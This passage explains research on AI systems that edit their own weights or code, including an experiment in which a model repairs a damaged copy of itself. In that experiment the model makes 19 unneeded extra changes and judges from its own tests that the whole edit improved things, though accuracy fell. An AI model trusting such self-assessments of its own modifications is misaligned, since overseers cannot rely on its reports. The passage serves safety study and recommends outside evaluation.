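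A short edit to the weights can still have effects that are very hard to foresee. Simple arithmetic shows that AIDE²'s selection rule never changes the winner, but no comparable calculation shows which problems a model will solve after someone adds 0.5 to a number in dozens of layers. That edit also affects how the model processes every text it reads, even text unrelated to mathematics. A change to code can be much more contained. For example, AIDE²'s memory of error messages does nothing unless at least 15% of recent attempts crash. Once such a change alters the prompt, though, its effect is no easier to foresee than that of an edit to the weights.

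Researchers can also test the parts of an edit separately, in code or in weights. Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved nothing. They then gave the copy to the original model to repair. The model found the damaged matrix, which contained a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped its extreme values. It also capped values in 19 other matrices. The whole edit raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The other 19 changes had therefore lowered accuracy by 22 points together, although the model had correctly concluded from its own tests that the whole edit was an improvement.

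Fan and colleagues want every model that edits itself to be evaluated for both safety and task performance, and the new version to be confirmed before anyone uses it.
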